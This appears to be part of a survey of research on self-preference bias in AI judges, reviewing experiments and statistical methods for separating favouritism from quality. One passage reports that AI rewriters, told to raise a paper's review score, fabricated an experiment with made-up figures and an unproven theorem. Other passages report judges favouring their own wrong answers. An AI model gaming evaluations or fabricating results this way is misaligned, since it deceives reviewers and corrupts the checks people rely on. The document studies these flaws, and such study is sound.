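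For the labelled experiment, each judge got 40 pairs of selections that it had scored almost equally in the blind condition, one of its own and one by another model. The prompt described each selection either as the judge's own or as another language model's, regardless of the truth:

| | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Really the judge's own | 4.92 | 4.50 |
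| Really another model's | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label had an effect of 0.43 points and the true source an effect of 0.02. The matching made the effect of the true source small, so the result doesn't show that true authorship is irrelevant. Suppose a judge overrates its own selections by half a point. Pairing selections with equal blind scores then matches each of its own with a rival's that is half a point better, and the two get equal scores again. The paper treats the near-zero effect as a check that the matching worked.

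The blind scores, like the nameless exams at Maastricht, also provide a baseline for telling favouritism from penalties. Six of the ten judges raised scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for selections labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for selections labelled as their own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for those labelled as another model's. Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both labels.

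The effect also appeared with full research proposals. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale. The label raised the novelty score by 0.24 points but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

### Telling a judge who it is

The phrase "your own selection" marks a paper as the judge's own for any judge, but a label such as "ChatGPT" does so only if the judge identifies itself as ChatGPT. Some models can't identify themselves correctly. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) exploited this in 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries.

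In the main task, a model saw a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and had to attach one of two names to each. On its public website, GPT-4o's answers favoured "GPT" over "Gemini" for 98% of the words. Through the programming interface that researchers normally use, the figure was 53%, which is no clear preference. The website's instructions apparently tell the model that it is ChatGPT, and the programming interface adds no such instruction. Without it, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted the premise when asked which version of Claude they were.

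Lehr and colleagues then stated each model's identity in the instructions, sometimes truthfully and sometimes falsely. GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini for 94% of the words when told it was ChatGPT, and for 0.2% when told it was Gemini. Preferences almost always followed the stated identity. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which favoured Gemini over GPT for 99% of the words when told its true identity and for 56% when told it was ChatGPT, so its preference weakened to near indifference but did not reverse.

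The effect also reached ratings, though it was much smaller there. GPT-4o assessed a job applicant who praised one chatbot and dismissed another:

| GPT-4o's instructions | Applicant praises GPT | Applicant praises Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| "You are ChatGPT" | 5.17 | 4.98 |
| "You are Gemini" | 5.05 | 5.12 |

The contrast was 0.25 points on a seven-point scale. In a similar test about the safety of a medical chatbot, it was 0.70. The predicted contrast was statistically significant in 11 of the 12 comparisons of this kind.

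These experiments don't measure self-preference in scoring because they included none of the model's own work, but they affect how to interpret a study that shows judges the authors' names. If the names don't change the scores, the judge may have no bias for or against its own name, or it may be unable to identify which name is its own. An experimenter can distinguish these explanations by stating the judge's identity in the instructions, although that adds another influence on the scores.

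### True and stated authors in one experiment

Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, measured both kinds of preference on the same texts. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each wrote to the same 30 briefs, on subjects from eigenvalues to parking appeals. One judge from each company scored the writing quality of all 90 texts from 0 to 10, with 12 readings under each of eight filenames. Some filenames named a chatbot or a person, and a neutral one did neither.

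To measure the response to true authorship, Popov used only the neutral filename. The severity and quality terms came from the six pairings in which judge and author belonged to different companies, and they predicted the score each judge should give its own family's texts. To measure the response to stated authorship, Popov compared the judge's own family name with the two rival names, on texts its family really had written:

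| Judge | Extra credit for own family's texts, neutral filename | Extra credit for own family's name on the same texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 |

An experiment that varied only the filenames would have shown almost no effect for Sol and missed Sonnet's negative result. The two columns measure different things, and neither predicts the other well.

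The first column still depends on the other judges being neutral between their rivals. With three judges, one judge's preference between its rivals can shift all the results. If Argon overrated Claude's texts by 0.56 points, Sonnet would appear to underrate its own family by 0.28 and Sol to overrate its own by 0.28, even if both were fair. Argon's own figure would be 0.28 too low.

The effect of stated authorship can vary with the text and with how the judge receives the filename. In an earlier experiment, Popov put the same filenames on four texts that Popov had written without AI. On average, Sonnet scored them 0.10 lower under Claude's name than under rival names. On single texts the difference ranged from −0.56 to +0.75, so a study with only a few texts could find an effect in either direction. In an exploratory check on one text, Claude's name raised the score by about 0.7 points when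 the filename was part of the prompt and lowered it by about 0.3 when the judge opened an uploaded file.

### Does rewriting escape the argument?

Rewriting a paper seems to change its true author but not its research. If Claude rewrites a GPT paper without altering its claims, the same research exists in two versions with different authors.

When Claude rewrites a paper by GPT, the two versions may differ in quality, because clear writing is part of a paper's quality. Claude also supplies only the wording, while GPT still chose the question, the evidence and the conclusions. Rewriting can show whether a judge's preference depends on wording, but only if someone other than the judge confirms that the versions are equally good. This method therefore still requires a second rater.

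Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 human-written résumés, removed only the opening summary from each, and had models write new ones from the rest. Judges then chose between two summaries of the same candidate. Xu and colleagues define bias as the share of choices for the judge's own text minus the share for the alternative. After they adjusted for features such as length and tone, the larger models had a bias of more than 65% toward their own summaries over the human ones. GPT-4o's bias exceeded 80%, which corresponds to choosing its own summary at least nine times out of ten.

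The summaries described identical candidates but may have differed in content, because the models never saw the original and could pick different facts to mention. DeepSeek-V3 had a 69% bias towards its own summaries over Llama 3.3 70B's, while GPT-4o showed no consistent preference for its own over other models'. GPT-4o's large bias against human writing may therefore have little to do with recognising itself.

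Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, made much smaller changes. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. Each model then judged its own answer against another model's, in both orders, and Mahbub and Feng excluded inconsistent verdicts. They concentrated on pairs in which the judge's answer was wrong and the other model's was right, and had a separate model replace two words of the judge's answer with synonyms.

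The judges became worse at identifying their own answers and chose the correct rival more often. In four additional models, the share of correct verdicts on such pairs rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. To check whether the synonyms had made the answers worse, Mahbub and Feng showed the same altered answers to judges that hadn't written them, and those judges' preferences moved much less. This comparison between an author and outside judges on the same pair of texts is the convincing part of the experiment. Human raters also found the versions equally good in 500 examples.

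Obfuscation could also make a judge less likely to choose its own answer when that answer was right. Across all pairs with one correct answer, six of nine judges still became more accurate, but DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points.

When the judge disguised the rival's answer more thoroughly, by paraphrasing it so that both answers were in the judge's own words, it became better at identifying its own answer and more likely to prefer it. Mahbub and Feng conclude that once style no longer separates the answers, the judge picks the one it agrees with. This is plausible, and if so, rewording cannot hide who wrote an answer when the two answers disagree in substance. But the paraphrase may also have weakened the rival's argument, since the judge was restating a view it had rejected. The quality checks Mahbub and Feng describe cover the synonyms, not the paraphrases.

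### Sixty rewritten papers

Rewriting whole papers changes more than style. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 rewrite 60 ICLR papers. Both models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed the papers before and after rewriting. The two rewriters, three reviewers and four versions of the instructions made 24 conditions. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10, although no one ran new experiments.

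The rewriters saw an AI review of the paper and were told to fix every weakness and aim for a score of 10. Most of the changes were stylistic, including many more hedging and emphatic words, but some altered the paper's claims. Baumann and colleagues inspected five of the papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. One had gained an invented experiment with made-up accuracy figures, and another had gained a new theorem without a proof. Part of the rise in scores may therefore come from fabricated content.

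It is also unclear whether reviewers favored their own rewrites. All three reviewers raised their scores most for GPT-5.4's rewrites, which suggests that GPT-5.4 was better at writing revisions that raise scores. GPT-5.1 therefore favored another model's rewrites over its own. Baumann and colleagues note that the GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which they consider consistent with self-preference. But Claude never rewrote a paper, so the difference is equally consistent with GPT reviewers raising their scores more for rewrites by any model.

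Both GPT models rewrote and reviewed, so their four average gains could form a two-by-two contrast, but the paper shows results for each pairing only in charts. In a fuller test, Claude and GPT-5.4 would each rewrite the same originals and review both versions. The contrast would isolate any preference for a reviewer's own wording, but it would again depend on a change of rater.

### Papers with several authors

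The interaction g(r, a) assumes that each paper has one author, but few recent papers fit that assumption. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* sorted 159 disclosure statements from ICLR 2027 papers by the most extensive use of AI each reported. That use was writing help in 61 papers, coding in 37, research help in 37, and largely independent research in 24. Every statement reported some use of AI, but most didn't name the model, so an analyst often couldn't record the true author even approximately.

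The study itself is an example. According to the paper's own statement, Claude Opus 5.5 helped design the experiments, wrote the code and drafted the text, while the human authors supplied the core ideas and reviewed every step. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed that paper, it would be reading text drafted by a related model about ideas that came from people. Calling this "own work" or "someone else's work" would be arbitrary. Many submissions to Agents4Science raise the same difficulty because they had more than one model among their authors.

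A judge may have written only part of an answer, even a short one. Mahbub and Feng combined one model's choice of answer with another model's explanation, so that a judge saw its own choice explained by a rival and the rival's choice explained by the judge. The three stronger judges became more likely to pick the rival's correct choice when they had written the explanation for it. The two weaker judges tended to pick the answer that the rival had explained. Mahbub and Feng interpret the stronger judges' behaviour as a preference for their own writing. But stronger models probably also write better explanations, and judges that chose the better explanation would produce both results.

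Forcing papers of mixed authorship into two groups usually makes self-preference look smaller. Suppose a judge gives an extra point to every paper it drafted. If another model drafted 20% of the papers recorded as the judge's own, and the judge drafted 20% of the rest, the measured difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. Collecting more papers with the same faulty records would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be centered on 0.6 points instead of 1.

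A better approach is to record who chose the question, who ran the analysis, who drafted the text and who edited it. An experimenter can also assign these roles. If two models each plan studies and each write up both sets of plans, there are four kinds of paper. Scores from both models and some outside judges can then show whether a model favours its own plans, its own prose, or only the combination. For papers that already exist, an analyst can limit "own work" to those a model produced alone and report papers with mixed authorship separately.

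## Separating favouritism from quality with an outside standard

A same-answer comparison removes only the quality that raters agree on. If they disagree about what makes a paper good, their disagreement stays in the interaction and looks like self-preference.

Suppose a score is a weighted average of marks for accuracy and caution. Model A's answers deserve 6 for accuracy and 9 for caution, and model B's deserve 9 and 6. As a judge, A puts one third of the weight on accuracy and two thirds on caution, while B does the reverse:

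| | A's answers | B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 8 | 7 |
| Judge B | 7 | 8 |

The two-by-two contrast is 8 + 8 − 7 − 7 = 2 points, although neither judge considers who wrote an answer. A third judge that weighs accuracy and caution equally gives both groups of answers 7.5, so A and B each seem to favour their own answers by one point.

### Is a difference in criteria a bias?

Some people would say these judges aren't biased. An Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the paper by Panickssery and colleagues includes a thought experiment to support this view. One model answers a subjective multiple-choice question and another marks the answer, which in effect means answering the question again. Two copies of one model will agree more often than two different models, so a model marks its own answers more generously. The same would happen if one person answered the question and marked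 the answer later. In the example above, judge A would also give 8 to another model's answer with the same merits.

The opposing view starts from the purpose of the evaluation. Spiliopoulou and colleagues define self-bias as a model scoring its own answers higher than equally good answers by others, where a reliable independent judge, such as a human expert, decides which answers are equally good. If experts weigh accuracy and caution equally, judge A is biased by this definition, whatever the reason for its scores. The same training also shapes both how a model writes and how it judges, so its high scores for its own answers are weak evidence that they are good.

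Spiliopoulou and colleagues don't use this definition consistently. They warn that if a judge prefers long answers and people don't, their method could wrongly count this preference as self-bias, which implies that it isn't self-bias.

Someone choosing a winner from a leaderboard doesn't need to know whether the judge favours its own answers or gives the wrong weight to certain features, because the ranking shifts either way. The difference matters more to someone trying to fix the judge, since clearer marking instructions might correct the weights but wouldn't necessarily stop favouritism. To tell the two apart, an evaluator can check whether the judge gives the same credit to other authors' answers with the same features.

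Judges can apply different criteria without showing much self-preference. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) compared judges trained to have different characters. A judge's character changed the scores it gave to identical stories, but judges only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family.

### A regression on human scores

An outside standard is a measure of quality that does not come from the judges being tested. Spiliopoulou and colleagues used human scores for this purpose, in a regression that can be written as:

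judge's score = overall level + judge's severity + b × human score + self-bias + family bias + dimension + noise

The slope b is the judge's sensitivity to the human score. If b is 0.8, an answer that people score one point higher gets 0.8 points more from the judge. Each judge has its own severity and sensitivity. The self-bias term applies only to the judge's own answers, and the family term only to answers by other models from the same developer. The dimension term allows for criteria on which judges score higher or lower than people do.

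In the paper's illustration, a judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a self-bias of 0.25. If its own answer and another model's answer both have a human score of 0.5, the judge gives 0.65 to its own answer and 0.40 to the other.

Nine models (three Claude, two GPT, two Llama 3 and two Mistral) each answered 596 question-answering and summarisation prompts, giving 5,364 answers. The same nine models judged the answers on completeness, conciseness, logical robustness, logical correctness, helpfulness and faithfulness to the source. Three trained annotators also scored every answer on each dimension, and the average of their scores served as the human score.

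GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed positive self-bias. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost none, and Llama 3 8B showed significant negative self-bias. The Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models from their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges didn't. The paper describes the self-bias of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as comparable to a score difference of 0.02. This difference is small, but the judges' average scores for the nine models mostly lay between 0.90 and 1.0, so it could change the order of two strong models.

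Self-bias also varied by dimension and task. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed more of it on logical correctness than on other dimensions, and most models showed more on question answering than on summaries. Llama 3 8B's negative self-bias came largely from its faithfulness scores. Human raters saw hardly any difference between models on this dimension, but the Llama judges marked every model down, and marked their own outputs down the most.

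### What a noisy standard does

Human scores contain errors, and the errors don't simply average out of this regression. Reliability is the share of the variation in the human scores that reflects real differences in quality. Suppose it is 0.6 among answers by the same author. Suppose also that a judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 to true quality, that its own answers really are 0.5 points better than the others, and that it has no self-bias at all:

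1. The judge gives its own answers 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 points more, because they are better.
2. Errors in the human scores weaken their relationship with the judge's scores. The regression finds a sensitivity of only 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.
3. The human averages still show the full gap of 0.5, because errors on single answers cancel over many answers. The regression therefore attributes 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.24 points to quality.
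4. The remaining 0.16 points appear as self-bias.

In general, the false self-bias is sensitivity × (1 − reliability) × quality gap. It is positive for models that write better than the others and negative for models that write worse. Having more people score each answer reduces it, but collecting more answers doesn't.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variable human scores can inflate their estimates. Agreement among their annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If we treat alpha as the reliability of one annotator, the average of three annotators' scores has a reliability of 3 × 0.28 / (1 + 2 × 0.28) = 0.54, slightly lower than in the example. Alpha was 0.47 for helpfulness and completeness but only about 0.15 for conciseness, logical robustness and faithfulness.

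The paper points out that all three annotators gave the same score 81% of the time, and that alpha tends to be low when most answers get the same score. This is a fair defence of the annotators, but the regression needs scores that separate better answers from worse ones. With a reliability of 0.54 and a sensitivity of 0.8, a true quality gap of 0.054 would produce a false self-bias of 0.02. Since most of the average scores lay within a range of 0.1, a strong model could plausibly have led the others by 0.054.

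Several of Spiliopoulou and colleagues' robustness checks don't address this problem because they rely on the same human scores. The results were similar when they allowed for answer length, replaced the straight line with a curve, or used ordinal models. Two other checks are more informative. Removing the weakest models' answers reduces the strong models' lead over the rest, so if noise had produced part of the self-bias, the self-bias should fall. It did fall slightly for every judge, but the estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained significant. The pattern also stayed much the same when they replaced the human scores with scores from judges in a different model family, which also have errors, but different ones from the annotators'.

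Noise also doesn't explain every result. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed positive self-bias although it is one of the older models. Noise could explain Llama 3 8B's negative result on faithfulness only if there were a real quality gap that the human averages failed to show. The study therefore provides reasonable evidence of some self-bias, but the size of that bias is much less certain than the confidence intervals suggest.

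An analyst who knows the reliability can correct for it. In the example, dividing the estimated sensitivity of 0.48 by 0.6 restores the true value of 0.8, and the false self-bias disappears. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest subtracting the estimated self-bias from a judge's scores, but this is risky without the correction. If noise produced the estimate, the subtraction would take points off a strong model for answers that were better.

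Subtracting the human score from the judge's score, instead of using a regression, avoids the effect of noise but assumes that the judge's sensitivity is exactly 1. In the example, the judge rates its own answers 0.40 points higher and people rate them 0.50 points higher, so the unbiased judge would seem to underrate itself by 0.10 points.

### Judges against human voters

Arena, which runs chatbot leaderboards based on users' votes, reports in *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, a post from 30 September 2026, that model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans prefer them. If people chose a model's answers in 40% of votes, for example, a judge with that bias would choose its own in 68%.

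This gap is much larger than the ones Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 and Claude-v1 in 2023. But comparison with human votes alone doesn't show how much of it is specific to the model that wrote the answers. If an unrelated judge chose the same answers in 60% of cases, 20 of the 28 percentage points would come from a preference that the models share and people don't, and 8 would be specific to the model judging its own answers.

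### Other models as the standard

Human scores are expensive, so some researchers take their standard from other models. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "gold judgments" from models as a stand-in for the true quality of an answer. Its DBG score is the score a judge gives its own answers minus the gold judgment of those answers. The paper compares judges of different versions, sizes and reasoning abilities, and reports that the style of the text and the judge's post-training both affected self-preference.

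The DBG score compares the judge's scores with gold judgments of the same answers, instead of with the panel's scores. If the scores are points on a scale, the DBG score therefore still includes the judge's severity.

Gold judgments are only as good as the models that supply them, and agreement between models doesn't show that they judge as people do. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five model judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table shows average correlations between pairs of raters:

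| What they rated | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the task was done properly | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Whether the answer made things up | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |

On the last two questions, the models agreed with one another about as well as people did, but they agreed much less with people. Averaging the five judges' scores brought them closer to the human scores. But Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of such judges would match people less well on these two questions than one more human rater does. A standard built from models can therefore be quite consistent while giving weight to things people don't care about.

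### Pairs of equal quality

An analyst can look only at pairs of equally good answers instead of adjusting for quality. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 questions. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored all 2,000 answers from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. Two answers to the same question counted as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. One such pair gave nearly identical instructions for cleaning a showerhead with a bag of vinegar.

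Yang and colleagues then measured how often a judge chose its own answer in these pairs, and subtracted a baseline taken from comparisons that left out the judge's own answers. They had first tested each judge on pairs with a gap of at least 2.5 points and excluded any that chose the better answer less than 80% of the time, because a judge that chose at random would otherwise have looked fair. The scoring cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human annotation.

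The two models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, and for 51.6% of answers they differed by more than the 0.25 points that defined a matched pair. To check the automatic method, three human experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality. They agreed with the method on 79.8% of pairs, which is a good result because Yang and colleagues deliberately chose close cases.

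Matching answers on noisy scores doesn't fully match their quality, for the same reason that the regression goes wrong. If a strong model's answer and a weak model's answer get the same score, the strong model's was probably scored a little too low and the weak model's a little too high. The scores from the two judge models correlated at 0.658, so their average has a reliability of about 0.79. Matching then leaves roughly 21% of the true quality gap between the models being compared, so if one model's answers are really a point better on average, they are still about 0.2 points better in the matched pairs.

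Imperfect matching could contribute to the study's main finding, that more capable models often show more self-preference. A strong model that is also a good judge might choose its own answer in a matched pair because that answer is still slightly better. The baseline leaves out the judge's own answers, so it can't correct for their remaining advantage. If the two scoring models share errors, the matching is worse than the correlation between their scores suggests.

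### Answers that a program can check

A correct answer to a mathematics problem is a far less noisy standard than a human score. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems, factual questions and programming tasks. Eleven judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven models, with each pair shown in both orders. For the main measures, the researchers kept only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

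When Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem in one of these pairs, that answer was correct 96.57% of the time. Chen and colleagues call this legitimate self-preference. But in the pairs where Qwen was wrong and the other model was right, Qwen still chose its own answer 86% of the time for mathematics problems and 73% of the time for factual questions.

The two figures for mathematics are compatible because Qwen was rarely the one that was wrong. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs, Qwen is correct in 960 and its rival in the other 40. If Qwen chooses its own answer in all 960 and in 34 of the 40, then 960 of its 994 choices for itself are correct, or about 97%. A judge that always chose itself without reading the answers would score 96%. The high legitimate share therefore shows that Qwen is good at mathematics, but it is almost no evidence of whether Qwen judges fairly.

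The 86% is more worrying. More capable judges tended to have a higher rate, at least in mathematics and factual questions, but the rate fell when judges reasoned longer before choosing. A model that got a problem wrong may also fail to recognise the right answer, so the rate needs to be compared with how often the judge votes for other models' wrong answers.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) make a related comparison in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. In rubric-based evaluation, the judge decides whether an answer meets each item on a list instead of giving one overall score. One experiment used 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. Another used 177 programming problems, with 5,685 code tests as the list items.

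For every item that an answer failed, Pombal and colleagues recorded whether the judge wrongly passed it. They divided the judge's rate of false passes for its own answers by its rate for answers from unrelated models. A judge that is equally lenient with everyone gets a ratio of 1, and a judge that wrongly passes its own failures twice as often gets 2. The table shows six of the twelve judges, with 95% intervals. The last column uses medical conversations, where the items are more subjective:

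| Judge | Instructions | Programming | Medical conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) | 1.00 (0.94–1.06) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 0.93 (0.86–1.01) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) | 1.12 (1.07–1.18) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) |
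| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) | 1.10 (1.08–1.12) |

Even with items that a program can check, eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1 for programming. The evidence from the instructions is much weaker, because eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1 but only two significantly so. The ratios also vary between tasks for the same judge. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, wrongly passed its own work more often than unrelated work in programming, but less often in medical conversations.

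GPT-5's ratio of 20 is based on few false passes, because GPT-5 judged 97% of all programming items correctly. A ratio can be very large when the rate for other models is close to zero. The intervals also treat every test as a separate observation, although one faulty program can fail dozens of tests. If GPT-5 judged that program correct, it would probably mark most of those tests as passed. The ratio may therefore depend on a small number of programs, and the true uncertainty is larger than the interval shows.

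The medical conversations came from HealthBench, which has 5,000 cases and 48,562 items. These items have no checkable answers, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges as the standard. The five included every judge in the table except GPT-5. If one of them wrongly passes its own answer, its vote can make that pass count as correct, which hides some of its self-preference. GPT-5 overestimated its own performance by about 4 points compared with the vote, and the largest distortion of any model's score was about 10 points. Self-preference was stronger for items about communication and emergency referrals than for items about accuracy.

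On the instruction prompts, self-preference was much more severe when judges chose between two answers than when they checked items or gave an overall score. A majority vote of five judges reduced self-preference but did not remove it.

When a program can check whether an answer meets a task's requirements, a judge's wrong verdict can't be explained as a difference in taste. If the task forbids commas, for example, passing an answer full of them is an error. Judges of essays or scientific papers can still differ over criteria, because a program can check some claims but can't decide how much originality or clarity should count.

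### A null result on health advice

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested for self-preference and found none. Three models, Sarvam-M, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 405B, answered the same health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, giving 405 answers in the main analysis. For each judge, the test had four steps:

1. Put the judge's scores on a common scale, measured in standard deviations.
2. Take the difference between the judge's score for an answer and its average score for all three answers to that question. This removes the judge's severity.
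3. Subtract the same difference in the human scores, to remove real differences in quality.
4. Subtract the average result for judges from other families, to remove anything that all the judges see in the answer.

The remaining preference, which is specific to one family, was +0.028 standard deviations for Sarvam-M (p = 0.58), −0.035 for Qwen3 (p = 0.71) and −0.008 for Llama (p = 0.95).

As long as all the judges scored the same answers, subtracting both the human score and the outside judges' average is no stricter than subtracting the outside judges' average alone. Step 3 subtracts the same human score from the tested judge's result and from every outside judge's result, so it cancels in step 4. The final figure would be identical if the human scores were random numbers. The test compares the judges' scores on the same answers, with severity removed, and the outside judges are its only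 standard.

The null result is still evidence against self-preference in these data, and against any large effect of differing criteria, unless the two offset each other. It can't rule out moderate effects. If the p-values are two-sided, they imply standard errors of about 0.05, 0.09 and 0.13, so the results are compatible with true effects of up to about 0.13 standard deviations for Sarvam-M and 0.25 for Llama.

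These judges were also poor at the task, as their scores correlated on average only 0.09 with the human scores and 0.18 with one another. When most of the variation in a judge's scores is noise, dividing by the standard deviation makes a given number of extra points look small. A judge that barely responds to an answer's content may also have little basis for preferring its own answers, so the result doesn't show that the same models would be fair on material they can judge well.

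## Whether judges favour their own wrong answers or fail on hard questions

When Chen and colleagues counted how often judges preferred their own wrong answers to correct ones, they could use only questions the judges had answered wrongly. A judge may choose poorly between answers to such questions, whoever wrote them.

Suppose a judge ignores who wrote each answer. It picks the correct answer 95% of the time on questions it can solve and picks at random on the rest. All its own wrong answers are to questions it can't solve, so it chooses them 50% of the time. On the questions it can solve, it chooses other models' wrong answers only 5% of the time. This tenfold difference comes entirely from the difficulty of the questions, even though it looks like favouritism.

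### Replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, which Dani Roytburg and colleagues published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, introduces a control for this problem. It works in five steps:

1. Take a question that the judge answered wrongly and a reference model answered correctly.
2. Show the judge both answers in both orders, and record the average probability that it votes for its own.
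3. Find other models that also got the question wrong. Put their answers in place of the judge's, one at a time, keep the reference answer, and record the average probability of a vote for the substitute.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.
5. Average the differences over all such questions, and test whether the average is above zero.

If s is the probability that the judge votes for the first of two answers to question x, the difference for one question and the test statistic over N questions are:

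Δ(x) = s(own wrong answer, reference) − s(substitute wrong answer, reference)

t = mean of Δ / (standard deviation of Δ / √N)

Here is an example with four questions:

| Question | Vote for own wrong answer | Vote for substitute | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.60 | +0.05 |

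Without the control, an analyst would report that the judge prefers its own wrong answers 65% of the time, but the control leaves only 5 percentage points that could be self-preference. Four questions are too few to distinguish that difference from zero, since its standard error is 6.5 percentage points and t is 0.8. With 100 questions and the same spread, t would be 3.9.

The judge, the question and the reference answer stay the same, so neither the question's difficulty nor the judge's general weakness can explain the difference. The text of the wrong answer does change.

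### What remains after the control

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier sets of experiments, including those of Chen, Panickssery, and Mahbub and Feng, with 37,448 comparisons in all. The results varied widely between judges and tasks:

| Judge | Task | Vote for own wrong answer | Vote for other models' wrong answers | Difference, points | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
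| Qwen2.5 72B | Mathematics (MATH500) | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Mathematics (MATH500) | 49.7% | 40.3% | +9.4 | 29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Exam questions (MMLU) | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Programming (MBPP+) | 29.6% | 28.6% | +1.0 | 107 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reading comprehension (QuALITY) | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 | 2,341 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | 104 |

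Qwen2.5 72B still substantially favoured its own wrong answers in mathematics. Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers in a third of the reading comprehension comparisons, but chose other models' wrong answers even more often.

The control also changes which judges look most biased. In programming, Qwen2.5 72B voted for its own wrong answers 25.8% of the time, one of the lowest rates among eleven judges. After the control, it had the largest remaining preference, at 10.3 points.

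The paper gives its main figure, 89.6%, three different meanings. In the introduction, it is the average share of measured self-preference that the control accounts for. The conference abstract can be read as saying that the findings that stay significant contain 89.6% of the self-preference, and the lay summary reports no sign of true self-preference in 89.6% of instances. The detailed results, which cover 54 combinations of judge and task, support the introduction. The average relative fall in measured self-preference is 89.6% without the four combinations in which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judged summaries, and about 93.5% with them.

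For every ten votes a judge gives to its own wrong answers, it would typically give about nine to another model's wrong answers to the same questions. This figure is an average of percentage falls in the difference, some of them above 100% because the difference became negative. For Qwen2.5 72B in mathematics, the fall was 63%.

The other headline figure, that about half of the findings remain significant, counts combinations of judge and task, of which 28 out of 54 remain significant. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) also interprets the result this way. But significance depends on the number of items and the spread of the votes as well as the size of the effect. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's one-point preference in programming is significant (p = 0.014), while Qwen2.5 7B's nine-point preference in mathematics is just short of significance (p = 0.051).

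Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before the verdict reduces self-preference, as Chen and colleagues had reported. With the control in place, the results were inconsistent. Llama 3.3 70B's self-preference on exam questions fell from 23.3 to 9.7 points, but Qwen2.5 14B's self-preference in mathematics rose from −2.8 to +18.4. The runs with reasoning contained many more items, so the changes may not come from reasoning alone.

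As further evidence that uncertainty drives the votes, Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 between the entropy of votes on the judge's own answers and the entropy of votes on the substitutes. Entropy measures how undecided a vote is but ignores its direction, so the correlation is weak evidence against self-preference. A judge that votes for its own wrong answer with probability 0.8 and for the substitute with probability 0.2 has the same entropy in both cases, even though it favours its own answer.

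### Some wrong answers are more convincing than others

Some wrong answers are easier to catch than others, since one may contain a slip in the last line and another may be nonsense. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking mathematical proofs and solutions step by step, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judged one another's work. All three caught errors by Claude, the weakest of them, more easily than errors by the other two.

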